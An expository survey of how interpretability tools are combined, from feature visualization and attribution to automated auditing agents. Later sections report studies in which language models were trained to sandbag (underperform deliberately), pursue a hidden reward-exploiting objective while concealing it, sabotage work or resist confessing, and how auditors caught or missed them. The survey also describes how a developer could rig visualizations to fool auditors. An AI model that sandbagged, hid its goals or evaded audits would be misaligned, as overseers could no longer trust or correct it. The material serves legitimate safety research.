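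The evidence for each separate claim is weaker. Generality depends mainly on the drawings, and purity is the least well supported of the four. Strong activations are very rare, and by the researchers' preferred measure, which weights each activation by its size, clear and imperfect curves make up only 55% of the neuron's total. The researchers suspect that labelling errors and noisy images account for the rest. They also spent months on ten neurons chosen as a promising case, and report that they had understood the basics at first glance. The example shows that different tools can support the same correct reading, but not how often a quick reading supported by two tools would survive this much testing.

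### Clear patterns that mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a case in which exemplars looked convincing but were unreliable. The sentences that most activated a single neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, suggested different meanings depending on which dataset they came from.

Like individual neurons, directions that combine the activations of many neurons could seem to encode one simple concept while encoding something far more complex. A clear pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron or direction most strongly is therefore weak evidence that it has a single meaning.

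Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activation space and to common text datasets covering only a narrow range of English. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in that space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Many people could inspect these sentences from one dataset and agree on the same incomplete interpretation. Repeating the search on a second dataset takes little effort and can show whether the interpretation is incomplete.

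Tests of neuron descriptions have a similar problem. Oikarinen and colleagues note that earlier studies asked people to compare a neuron's description with the images that most activate the neuron, which are often the same images the description was based on. Agreement then doesn't show whether the description fits the neuron's weaker activations, or whether other images of the same concept activate the neuron.

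Feature visualization uses no dataset, but it can also mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a "fooling circuit" of six units into InceptionV1. One unit is a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit's final unit copies a feather detector when the input is a photograph and a donut detector when it is synthetic. Feature visualization generates synthetic images, so it shows a donut, although the final unit responds to feathers in ordinary photographs. The researchers used such circuits to rearrange the visualizations of the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer almost identical without losing accuracy.

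An investigator who also checked exemplars would see feathers and notice the conflict. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining visualizations with other methods, but warn that someone can manipulate exemplars too. If a network's developer has something to hide, an auditor can't assume that two tools will err independently, because the developer could make both give the same wrong answer.

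Visualizations may be unrepresentative even when nobody has tampered with them. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that a class's visualization caused in an ordinary InceptionV1 with those from photographs of that class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. The test covered only visualizations of last-layer units, so it does not directly undermine the evidence for curve detectors, which are much earlier in the network. The researchers also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least is not, in general, enough to predict its response to other inputs.

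### What disagreement can mean

The simplest explanation for a disagreement is that one tool is wrong. In the example with 1,000 units, if one tool flags a unit and the other doesn't, the evidence cancels and the probability returns to 10%, but only because the tools have the same error rates. Suppose instead that the second tool flags just 40% of dog detectors and 10% of other units. A flag from it still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence because the tool misses most dog detectors. If the tools' errors are independent, a unit that only the first tool flags has a 23% chance of being a dog detector.

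When two tools disagree, both may also be partly right, as with the language-model unit whose exemplars were about business but whose effect on the output was related to war. Or the tools may measure different things, which seems to explain much of the disagreement between attribution methods.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. To judge disagreement, the data scientists mainly compared the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the score. The researchers based six measures on these criteria and used them to compare six attribution methods on tables, news text and photographs. On news text, most pairs of methods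 put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position.

High agreement was sometimes less impressive than it looked, because the methods had few features to choose from. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features, and the researchers compared each method's top five. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

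On the tabular data, methods with similar designs agreed. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, agreed with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad both disagreed with the other two. A linear model with the output 3a + b shows why. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give a and b scores of 3 and 1 for every input, while gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give them scores of 3a and b. If a is 1 and b is 5, plain gradients rank a first and gradient × input ranks b first. Both rankings are correct, because the output is more sensitive to a but b contributed more to it for this input.

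Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, most of whom had experience with attribution methods, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different attribution methods agree more. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement is weaker evidence that either explanation is correct when the network has been trained to produce it.

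#### Disagreement within one tool

Before comparing two tools, investigators should check whether each one gives consistent results. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix includes this check. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies their approach to ergonomic assessments, explains that the highest correlations in the matrix should be those that measure each method's reliability.

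In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how reliable it is to search for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model's task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something from the other. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the circuit was spread.

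In Mahale's study, two combinations of settings led to different statements 73% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common located it in the late layers. At a fixed circuit size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the method was not producing noise. The study covered only one model and one task, but if a change of settings can change the answer from early layers to late ones, a similar conflict between two tools may have nothing to do with the difference between the tools.

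#### More than one correct account

A network may also support several explanations equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms could match the same network's internal activity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes different circuits that implement the same computation. Mahale considered this explanation for the conflicting statements about GPT-2 but found that the circuits were also functionally unrelated.

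Results that seem to conflict can be more informative together than either is alone. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice, whose neurons on both sides of the brain stay active while the animal prepares to move. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before it was time to move. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Similarly, someone who ablates a single unit in a neural network and sees no effect could ablate a second unit along with it to test whether the second compensates for the first.

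Researchers sometimes disagree about which explanation applies. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied cases in which replacing a language model's activation along one direction changes its answer, but replacing the activations of the whole layer component containing that direction does not. They call the narrower intervention's apparent success an illusion because it can work by activating a normally dormant pathway. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

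### Conflicting evidence in a sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which investigators had to act on conflicting evidence. A red team prepared five language models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could. Cedar did badly on many tests unless its prompt contained a password, and Oak did badly only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign. Some of the five also had harmless quirks meant to cause false alarms. For example, Baobab and Oak overused double negatives, and Maple occasionally switched languages.

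A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They read transcripts, tried prompts that might improve performance, and used probes trained to distinguish a model's activations when it was pretending to be honest from its activations when it was pretending to be dishonest. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was sandbagging. To win the game, the team had to assign at least 90% confidence to every sandbagging model, so the high figures are probably exaggerated.

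| Model | True status | Deception probes | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | High scores across many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | No interpretable pattern | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | False alarms from double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | High scores against a small baseline | 91% | 49% |
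| Yew | Benign | No consistently high scores | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the team was right only about Oak. Transcripts and prompting had both made Cedar look harmless, but both methods depend on the model's outputs, and the red team had trained Cedar to closely imitate a weaker model's outputs. The probes, which read activations, gave Cedar high scores at both layers tested. The team still named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed.

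The team had good reasons to distrust the probes. Double negatives visibly triggered the probes in two models, and the team had no clean way to correct for this. Maple's scores were high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared in a later analysis with a larger set.

One additional check did help, in which the team prompted models to underperform and checked whether the probe scores rose as the test results fell. Oak's probe scores did not rise, so the team disregarded its probe. Later analysis confirmed that the probes on Oak could not detect its sandbagging. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), which collects six apparent findings that closer inspection did not support, similarly recommends testing the tool on known positive cases and then confirming it with a different kind of check.

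In phase two, the team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's results then improved sharply on several tests, which agreed with the probe results and convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the hacking challenges. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

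But training also raised the benign Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, so the team continued to suspect it. An automated transcript review had already flagged Baobab's answers on that test as strong evidence of sandbagging, and the probes had raised false alarms on the same model. All three tools wrongly suggested that Baobab was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues partly blame the planted quirks for false alarms in both the transcripts and the probes, so those alarms may share a cause. The gain from training had a simpler explanation, since training can improve benign models too. The AI Security Institute's summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, describes training as a reliable way to remove sandbagging but a less reliable way to detect it.

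The study included only ten models, counting those from a practice game, and one blue team. Taylor and colleagues therefore could not estimate how often each method raises a false alarm, let alone how often two methods raise the same one. An investigator would need both rates to calculate how strongly agreement between two methods supports a conclusion.

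## Using one tool's output to direct the next

Investigators who look for agreement between tools want each tool's result to be independent of the others. When they use one tool's output to direct the next, they deliberately give up some of that independence. This can save a lot of work, since a large network has far more units, inputs and training documents than anyone could examine. SNAFUE, for instance, used synthetic patches to pick 300 photographs out of more than 265,000.

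An early example is *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), an interactive article about InceptionV1 that joined feature visualization to attribution. Suppose someone wants to know why the network classified a photograph as a Labrador retriever and not as some other class. The article's interface takes three steps:

1. Feature visualization gives every channel in a layer a picture, so that a channel number becomes, say, a floppy ear.
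2. Attribution estimates how much each channel contributed to each class, and the interface keeps only the channels that contributed most.
3. When the user points at one of these channels, a heat map shows where in the photograph it is active.

The attribution method is gradient × input, applied to a channel's activations and summed over positions in the image. This gives each channel a score, but interpreting the score requires feature visualization to show what the channel responds to. Feature visualization produces hundreds of pictures, and the scores are needed to tell which ones mattered for this photograph.

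Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues called their interfaces speculative, and the article reports no test of whether users reached better conclusions with them. They also doubted both components, because a channel may not mean the same thing in every photograph and many attribution methods are unreliable. They trusted attribution more between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear, than across many layers. Both problems can affect the sequence. For example, if attribution wrongly discards a channel, the user never sees its picture.

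### Agents that choose the next experiment

The designers of that interface fixed the order of the steps in advance. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) left the order to an AI agent called MAIA. In MAIA, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads text and images, writes short programs that call interpretability tools and uses the results of each program to write the next one.

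MAIA often starts with exemplars, the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activate a unit. If several of them contain bow ties, it can generate new images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or use an editing tool to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, and then measure the unit's activation on each image. The image generator follows a written prompt and, unlike feature synthesis, does not optimise the image to activate the unit. MAIA therefore needs a hypothesis to write a useful prompt, and it gets one from the exemplars.

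The researchers tested the value of MAIA's tools by removing some of them, using 25 units from each of three vision networks. They report that MAIA was less accurate on average with only exemplars or only generated images than with both. They also replaced the image generator, Stable Diffusion, with the newer DALL-E 3. To score a label, they generated neutral images and images that should activate the unit if the label was right. The table shows the difference in average activation between the two sets. These differences can be compared within a row but not between rows.

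| Network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

The column headings don't make clear whether the agent could still look up exemplars when it used either generator, so the numbers are better evidence for the value of generated images than of exemplars. The benefit was large for CLIP and modest for the other two networks, and with 25 units per network the modest differences could easily be noise. On ResNet-152, switching to a better generator helped more than adding the original one had. But the published version of the study also used DALL-E 3 to make its test images, which may have favoured an agent that had experimented on the same kind of image.

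A second experiment shows more clearly what testing adds to exemplars. The researchers trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each usually shown against one kind of background. It scored 73.1% when tested with the backgrounds changed. They then used a regression to choose the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the last layer. MAIA examined each of these, often by generating images of the breeds in different settings, and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier built on those 22 neurons scored 83.7%, while one built on all 50 scored 77.9%.

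Rott Shaham and colleagues repeated the selection with methods that only label exemplars. The score was 78.6% with MILAN, an earlier labelling model, and 69.0% with GPT-4V. MAIA also uses GPT-4V, so most of its 14.7-point advantage over GPT-4V labelling probably comes from being able to run experiments, although MAIA also used more computation. Exemplars are especially weak evidence here because the photographs available to the agent had the same misleading backgrounds as the training data.

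MAIA also made mistakes that a fixed procedure would not. Sometimes, when a single generated image activated a unit more than any exemplar had, the agent stopped testing and wrote a label that fitted only that image. The editing tool did not always follow instructions, which could mislead the agent about what the unit had responded to. The agent's ability also matters. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tried three open models in place of GPT-4V, but they failed to write working code and lost track of images in long prompts.

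#### Testing the conclusion before accepting it

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) added a step to catch wrong conclusions. Its agent, SAIA, investigates what a vision model relies on to recognise something. For example, SAIA might conclude that a model recognises teddy bears best in educational settings. A separate language model then writes prompts for teddy bears in those settings and elsewhere, and an image generator produces the pictures. If the vision model's scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA runs more experiments, taking the failed predictions into account. In the teddy bear example, it found that the highest scores went to images of a child playing with the bear. SAIA usually stopped after two to four rounds.

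To test SAIA against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 vision models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and underlying language model. They also did better than the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so the improvement doesn't come merely from more attempts.

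SAIA had an advantage in this comparison because the final score resembled the test it had used to check itself. Its lead was smaller on a different measure, in which a language model compared descriptions with the true dependency. For models with strong dependencies, the language model preferred SAIA's description about 60% of the time. The check seemed most useful for models that depended on two attributes together, such as a bench detector that needed the bench to be both wooden and on a beach. There were only five such models. SAIA found both attributes in four of them, and the agent without the check found both in none. In another five models, either attribute was enough to produce a high score. SAIA found both attributes in just one of these, probably because finding the first was enough to pass its own test.

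#### Agents for language-model units

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes similar agents built for language models. One component finds SAE units that distinguish categories of text, such as French and German, and another explains those units. A language model coordinates the components and tests the explanations.

A good baseline for any such agent uses the same tools but doesn't use earlier results to choose later experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one that runs every available tool on ten prompts and gives all the results to a language model at once. An agent has to beat this baseline to show that choosing experiments in sequence adds something beyond the tools themselves.

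Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their agent with Delphi, a program that explains SAE units from exemplars in a single pass. The agent could also test invented sentences, look up the tokens a unit promotes and steer the model. On 27 units from a small Gemma model, the agent's explanations scored 81.6% on average, and Delphi's scored 83.8%.

The scoring method accounts for part of this disappointing result. It measures how well a language model can use an explanation to predict where the unit activates, so information about the unit's effect on the output doesn't raise the score. The agent rarely used steering, even though Parkhamchuk and Payne had included it for units that are best described by their outputs. Interpretability researchers with similar tools scored only 67.6%. One of them found that a unit predicted words related to applications, but this explanation scored 55% on one of the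 measures, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. The agent also tended to forget useful early findings during long investigations, and sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one. Giving it a tool for saving notes, and having it reread them before answering, consistently helped.

### From an SAE unit to the training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which people had to find an objective planted in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chatbot developers often train a separate reward model to imitate human judgements, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. The planted objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when the score is a mistake.

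To plant the objective, a red team invented 52 mistakes, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They generated articles, memos and research abstracts that described these mistakes as real, and continued the model's training on these documents. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones it read about in a prompt, so it had learned something more general than the 47 behaviors it was trained on. The red team also trained it not to reveal the objective.

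Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, they had to attribute its odd behaviour to mistakes by reward models and list more than 90% of the 52. Three of the teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The samples included 4.5 million pieces of text, of which about 450 (0.01%) were the invented documents. The table shows the total hours of work each team took to discover that the model knew about the mistakes.

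| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE unit | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, prefilled answers and SAE units | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Not discovered | More than 70 |

Team 1 succeeded through the work of one researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the SAE units that were active at the final full stop. After almost 200 units, the researcher found one whose exemplars were about mistakes by reward models. The exemplars came from the training data, so they led straight to the invented documents. The successful teams then completed their lists by searching the data and asking the model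 to list such mistakes. The model's answers also served as a behavioural check that it had learned what the documents described.

Team 2 took a longer route, alternating between black-box and white-box tools. The team first chatted with the model and recorded odd behaviours, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. They found an SAE unit that was active at these abrupt changes of subject, then looked at units with similar directions. One of these responded to text in brackets, and its exemplars included training conversations in which the red team had accidentally left a tag marking hidden reasoning. Team 2 used the tag in prefill attacks, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. These attacks revealed more odd behaviours. When the team listed the behaviours in a prompt, the eighth most active SAE unit was one for mistakes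 by reward models.

Team 3 managed without using SAEs or the weights. They started the model's answers with a fake private note ending "I should remember not to mention" and collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the fictional source of the 52 mistakes. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when a search for an invented person's name turned up one of the documents. Marks and colleagues regard the name as an accident of how they generated the data, but think the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

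Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but the team found fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never identified the cause. Marks and colleagues believe the task was possible without the data, because the model would describe the Oxford study in detail if asked directly.

#### What the game can say about each tool

The game shows that going from an SAE unit to training documents to the model's own answers can work, but it doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. Teams 1 and 2 had the same tools, but Team 2 needed about 20 times as many hours. The two had started as a single team, which the organisers split after one member solved the game in 90 minutes, so Team 1's time is that of the quickest person in a larger group. Team 3, which worked without SAEs, was also faster than Team 2.

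Team 3 had two advantages over Team 4, the training data and the weights, but it did not use the weights, so the data was the clearest difference between them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the game, calls access to the data crucial. But Team 4's researchers also came from outside Anthropic, so the teams differed in more than their access to the data. Anthropic has since given the same task to automated agents, which makes it possible to repeat an investigation many times.

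After the game, Marks and colleagues tested individual techniques themselves, now knowing the answer. They used Team 1's sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search ran on a small separate model, without using the network under investigation. Team 1 might therefore have succeeded without the SAE, so the team's success is weak evidence that the SAE had exposed hidden knowledge.

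SAEs did better than searching the training documents when researchers started from an example of the behaviour. Anthropic describes a model that adds chocolate to an omelette recipe. A search for similar training documents returns ordinary recipes, but the SAE units active while the model writes the recipe include some that represent mistakes by reward models. Researchers can then steer with those units to test whether they affect the recipe, which they can't do with a document search.

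However, Marks and colleagues found that the size of a unit's steering effect usually made sense but its sign often didn't. For example, some units related to reward-model mistakes appeared to suppress the behaviour they should have promoted. Ranking units by the absolute size of their effect at a high steering strength did find the relevant ones, but the researchers chose those settings knowing which units they were looking for and were unsure whether they would work elsewhere.

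### Audits before a model's release

By 2026, Anthropic was combining an automated agent with a human investigator to check its models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this process on five models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They had trained three of the models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or breaking code, but not to hide it. The other two were benign.

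The automated agent, a version of the program Petri, started from about 700 instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models in different situations. It scored and summarised each transcript, then averaged the scores and wrote an overall report on each model. These steps are all black-box. Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to read the reports and whichever transcripts he chose. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

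The reports and average scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them, many of which showed milder bad behaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading high-scoring transcripts. The most useful scores included one for bizarre behaviour, which the agent had not designed to measure sabotage. So the agent's scores directed a person to the evidence even when the agent's own conclusion was wrong.

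The test would have been easier if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models, because the saboteurs' average scores would have stood out. Saboteurs that concealed their aims would have made it harder. Bowman also missed some evidence. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one model continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. After their own game, Marks and colleagues had studied this method of getting a model to complete text outside its usual assistant role.

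### How errors pass along a chain

Suppose an investigation has three steps. An SAE proposes a unit, exemplars suggest what it means, and steering shows what it does. If each step is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right in

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51% of investigations. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 40%, if no two steps ever fail in the same investigation, to 80%, if they always fail together. A fourth step of the same quality would lower the independent figure to 41%.

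A chain can do better if a later step catches the mistake. Let p be the probability that the chain's conclusion is right, c the share of wrong conclusions that a final check rejects, and r the share of right conclusions that it rejects by mistake. If investigators start again after every rejection, and each attempt is independent, the conclusion they finally accept is right with probability

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

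When a conclusion has probability p = 0.512 of being right, a check that rejects three-quarters of wrong conclusions and no right ones raises that probability to 81% for conclusions that pass. If the check also rejects a quarter of right conclusions, the probability rises only to 76%, and the investigators need about two complete attempts on average to get a conclusion that passes. A check that rejects right and wrong conclusions equally often adds work but leaves the probability at 51%.

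SAIA checks its own conclusions in this way, but the check uses generated images, as the agent's experiments do. If the generator drew every teacher in a classroom, the experiments and the check could both miss that a model was recognising the classroom. A steering test has the same weakness if the investigator judges its results by looking for the label the exemplars suggested.

Investigators can also pass on more than one answer. Team 1 in the auditing game had recorded activations at a poor position in the sentence, so the relevant unit ranked much lower than it would have at the word "behaviors". The researcher still found it by going through almost 200 units, but would have missed it by inspecting only the top 20. Bowman recovered from the agent's faulty reports because he still had the transcripts. FEUD, the competition entry that turned synthetic patches into clearer pictures, gave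 people only the final image, so they had no way to see that an early caption was wrong. Keeping more candidates takes more reading time, which limits how many can be kept in a chain with many steps.

### Training networks to suit later tools

Making each step more reliable also helps. If the three steps were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, the whole chain would be right 73% of the time. One way to do this is to train the network so that the tools work better on it. Both successful combinations mentioned in the survey by Räuker and colleagues involved this kind of training.

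Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2019 that adversarial training improves feature synthesis. At each training step, the procedure finds a small change to the image that makes the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network on the changed image. The network learns to ignore patterns that people cannot see. Synthesis then tends to produce recognisable pictures without the penalties and jittering that ordinary networks require. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs and takes much longer, because finding each change requires several extra calculations.

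Wong and colleagues (2021) simplified only the final layer of a network. In a ResNet-50, this layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of about 2,000 units. They refitted it with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, so each class depends on far fewer units. An investigator can then apply feature visualization to every unit that directly affects a class. Refitting the layer takes much less computation than adversarial training and usually lowers accuracy only slightly. However, the remaining units may still be polysemantic, and the layers that compute them are as hard to understand as before.

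In both cases the investigator studies a changed network. That is fine for a developer who plans to use the changed version, but someone auditing an existing network can't assume the findings apply to the original. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also warns against training a network directly on how it looks in an interpretability interface, because the network might learn to produce a misleading display. Adversarial training and sparse final layers avoid the most direct form of this problem, since neither rewards the network for what a tool shows.

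In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of a small final layer by using several tools to build it. They start with a frozen network, an ordinary classifier trained on its activations, and an SAE with thousands of units. In each round, they find the inputs on which a small, readable classifier differs most from the ordinary one. They use attribution to find which parts of those inputs the ordinary classifier uses and the small one neglects. From the SAE units active in those parts, they choose the one that best accounts for the remaining difference, add it to the small classifier, and retrain that classifier.

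After the units are selected, an agent like MAIA can name them by generating and editing images. Testing thousands of SAE units this way would be impractical, but testing a few dozen is practical, and a person can check the names afterwards. Stammer and colleagues report that their classifiers used about a tenth as many units as comparable methods and stayed close to the ordinary classifier's accuracy. Even a correctly named unit may not be trustworthy, because the classifier may depend on it due to a coincidence in the training data. Stammer and colleagues therefore recommend that someone who knows the subject review the whole set.

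## When extra tools make an investigation worse

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can, however, rerun an AI agent with a single tool added or removed and measure how its success rate changes. In several of these experiments, the agent succeeded less often when it had an extra tool or extra data.

### Agents in the hidden-objective game

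In 2025 Anthropic built an investigator agent and tested it on the game in which human teams had looked for a model's planted objective. The objective was to exploit the mistakes of reward models. The agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning and inspect SAE units. It found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

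The copies had no new tools, so the gain came from repeating the investigation and pooling the results. If runs are independent and the outer agent recognises every correct finding, four runs would together succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the measured rates may not hold elsewhere. Still, any new tool would have to do better than repeating the old investigation.

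Anthropic also compared agents with different tools and found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. These may not have been separate sources of evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents about reward models, but failed with an SAE whose training data lacked those documents. They suggest that the first SAE may have worked as a complicated form of semantic search. In that case, both tools lead to the same documents, and an agent that has one gains little coverage from the other.

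Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a newer agent and a different tool, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA). In an NLA, one language model describes an activation vector in a few paragraphs of text, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can include false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

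The researchers trained the NLA and a new SAE on generic text without the invented documents, then gave the agent different subsets of tools. With the NLA, the agent could identify the objective without searching any training data, which agents had not reliably done with earlier tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. Its units corresponded to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the idea that connected them.

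Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could also search the data from later stages. The agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages, so they mostly searched that data when they could. When they had only the first-stage text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA did not help in that setting, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it "almost a distraction" from a search that already worked.

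The NLA's success has some caveats. The researchers read activations at a layer where earlier work had found a relevant unit, and the output of NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models. They also started the NLA's training from a copy of the model under investigation, so some of its output may have come from what the copy had already learned about the documents. Finally, the NLA mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already seen to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

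### AuditBench

Both studies investigated a single planted objective, so their results may depend on how Anthropic planted it. For AuditBench, released in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

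The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained transcript models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained document models on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaves this way. Many document models revealed the behaviour too easily. In their summary of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript models on about 9%.

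They therefore trained the models to resist confessing, again in two ways. An automated attacker collected confessions, and another language model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learned to avoid the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models. A data error had caused some of the first KTO models to write the user's next message after their own, so the researchers retrained them and repeated the experiments.

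The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Sheshadri and colleagues compared chat alone with 12 other configurations, each of which added one tool:

- Four black-box tools gave the agent other ways to question the model. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's message, and text completion makes it continue a raw text. The fourth tool provides transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing program.
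- Five white-box tools read or changed activations. They were an SAE, the logit lens (which shows the tokens that an earlier layer already favours), activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and two kinds of steering.
- Three scaffolded tools automated prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all, and returned the results to the agent.

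Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model. The table shows the study's success rates for all the models together.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |

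The standard error of the difference between two configurations is about 2 points, so the three ordinary black-box tools had no detectable effect. Honesty steering clearly did harm. Petri's 4.6-point loss is about twice the standard error.

#### Easier and harder models

The white-box tools helped on some kinds of model and hurt on others. The next table shows the average change from adding one of the five tools.

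| Planted with | Hardened with | Average change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
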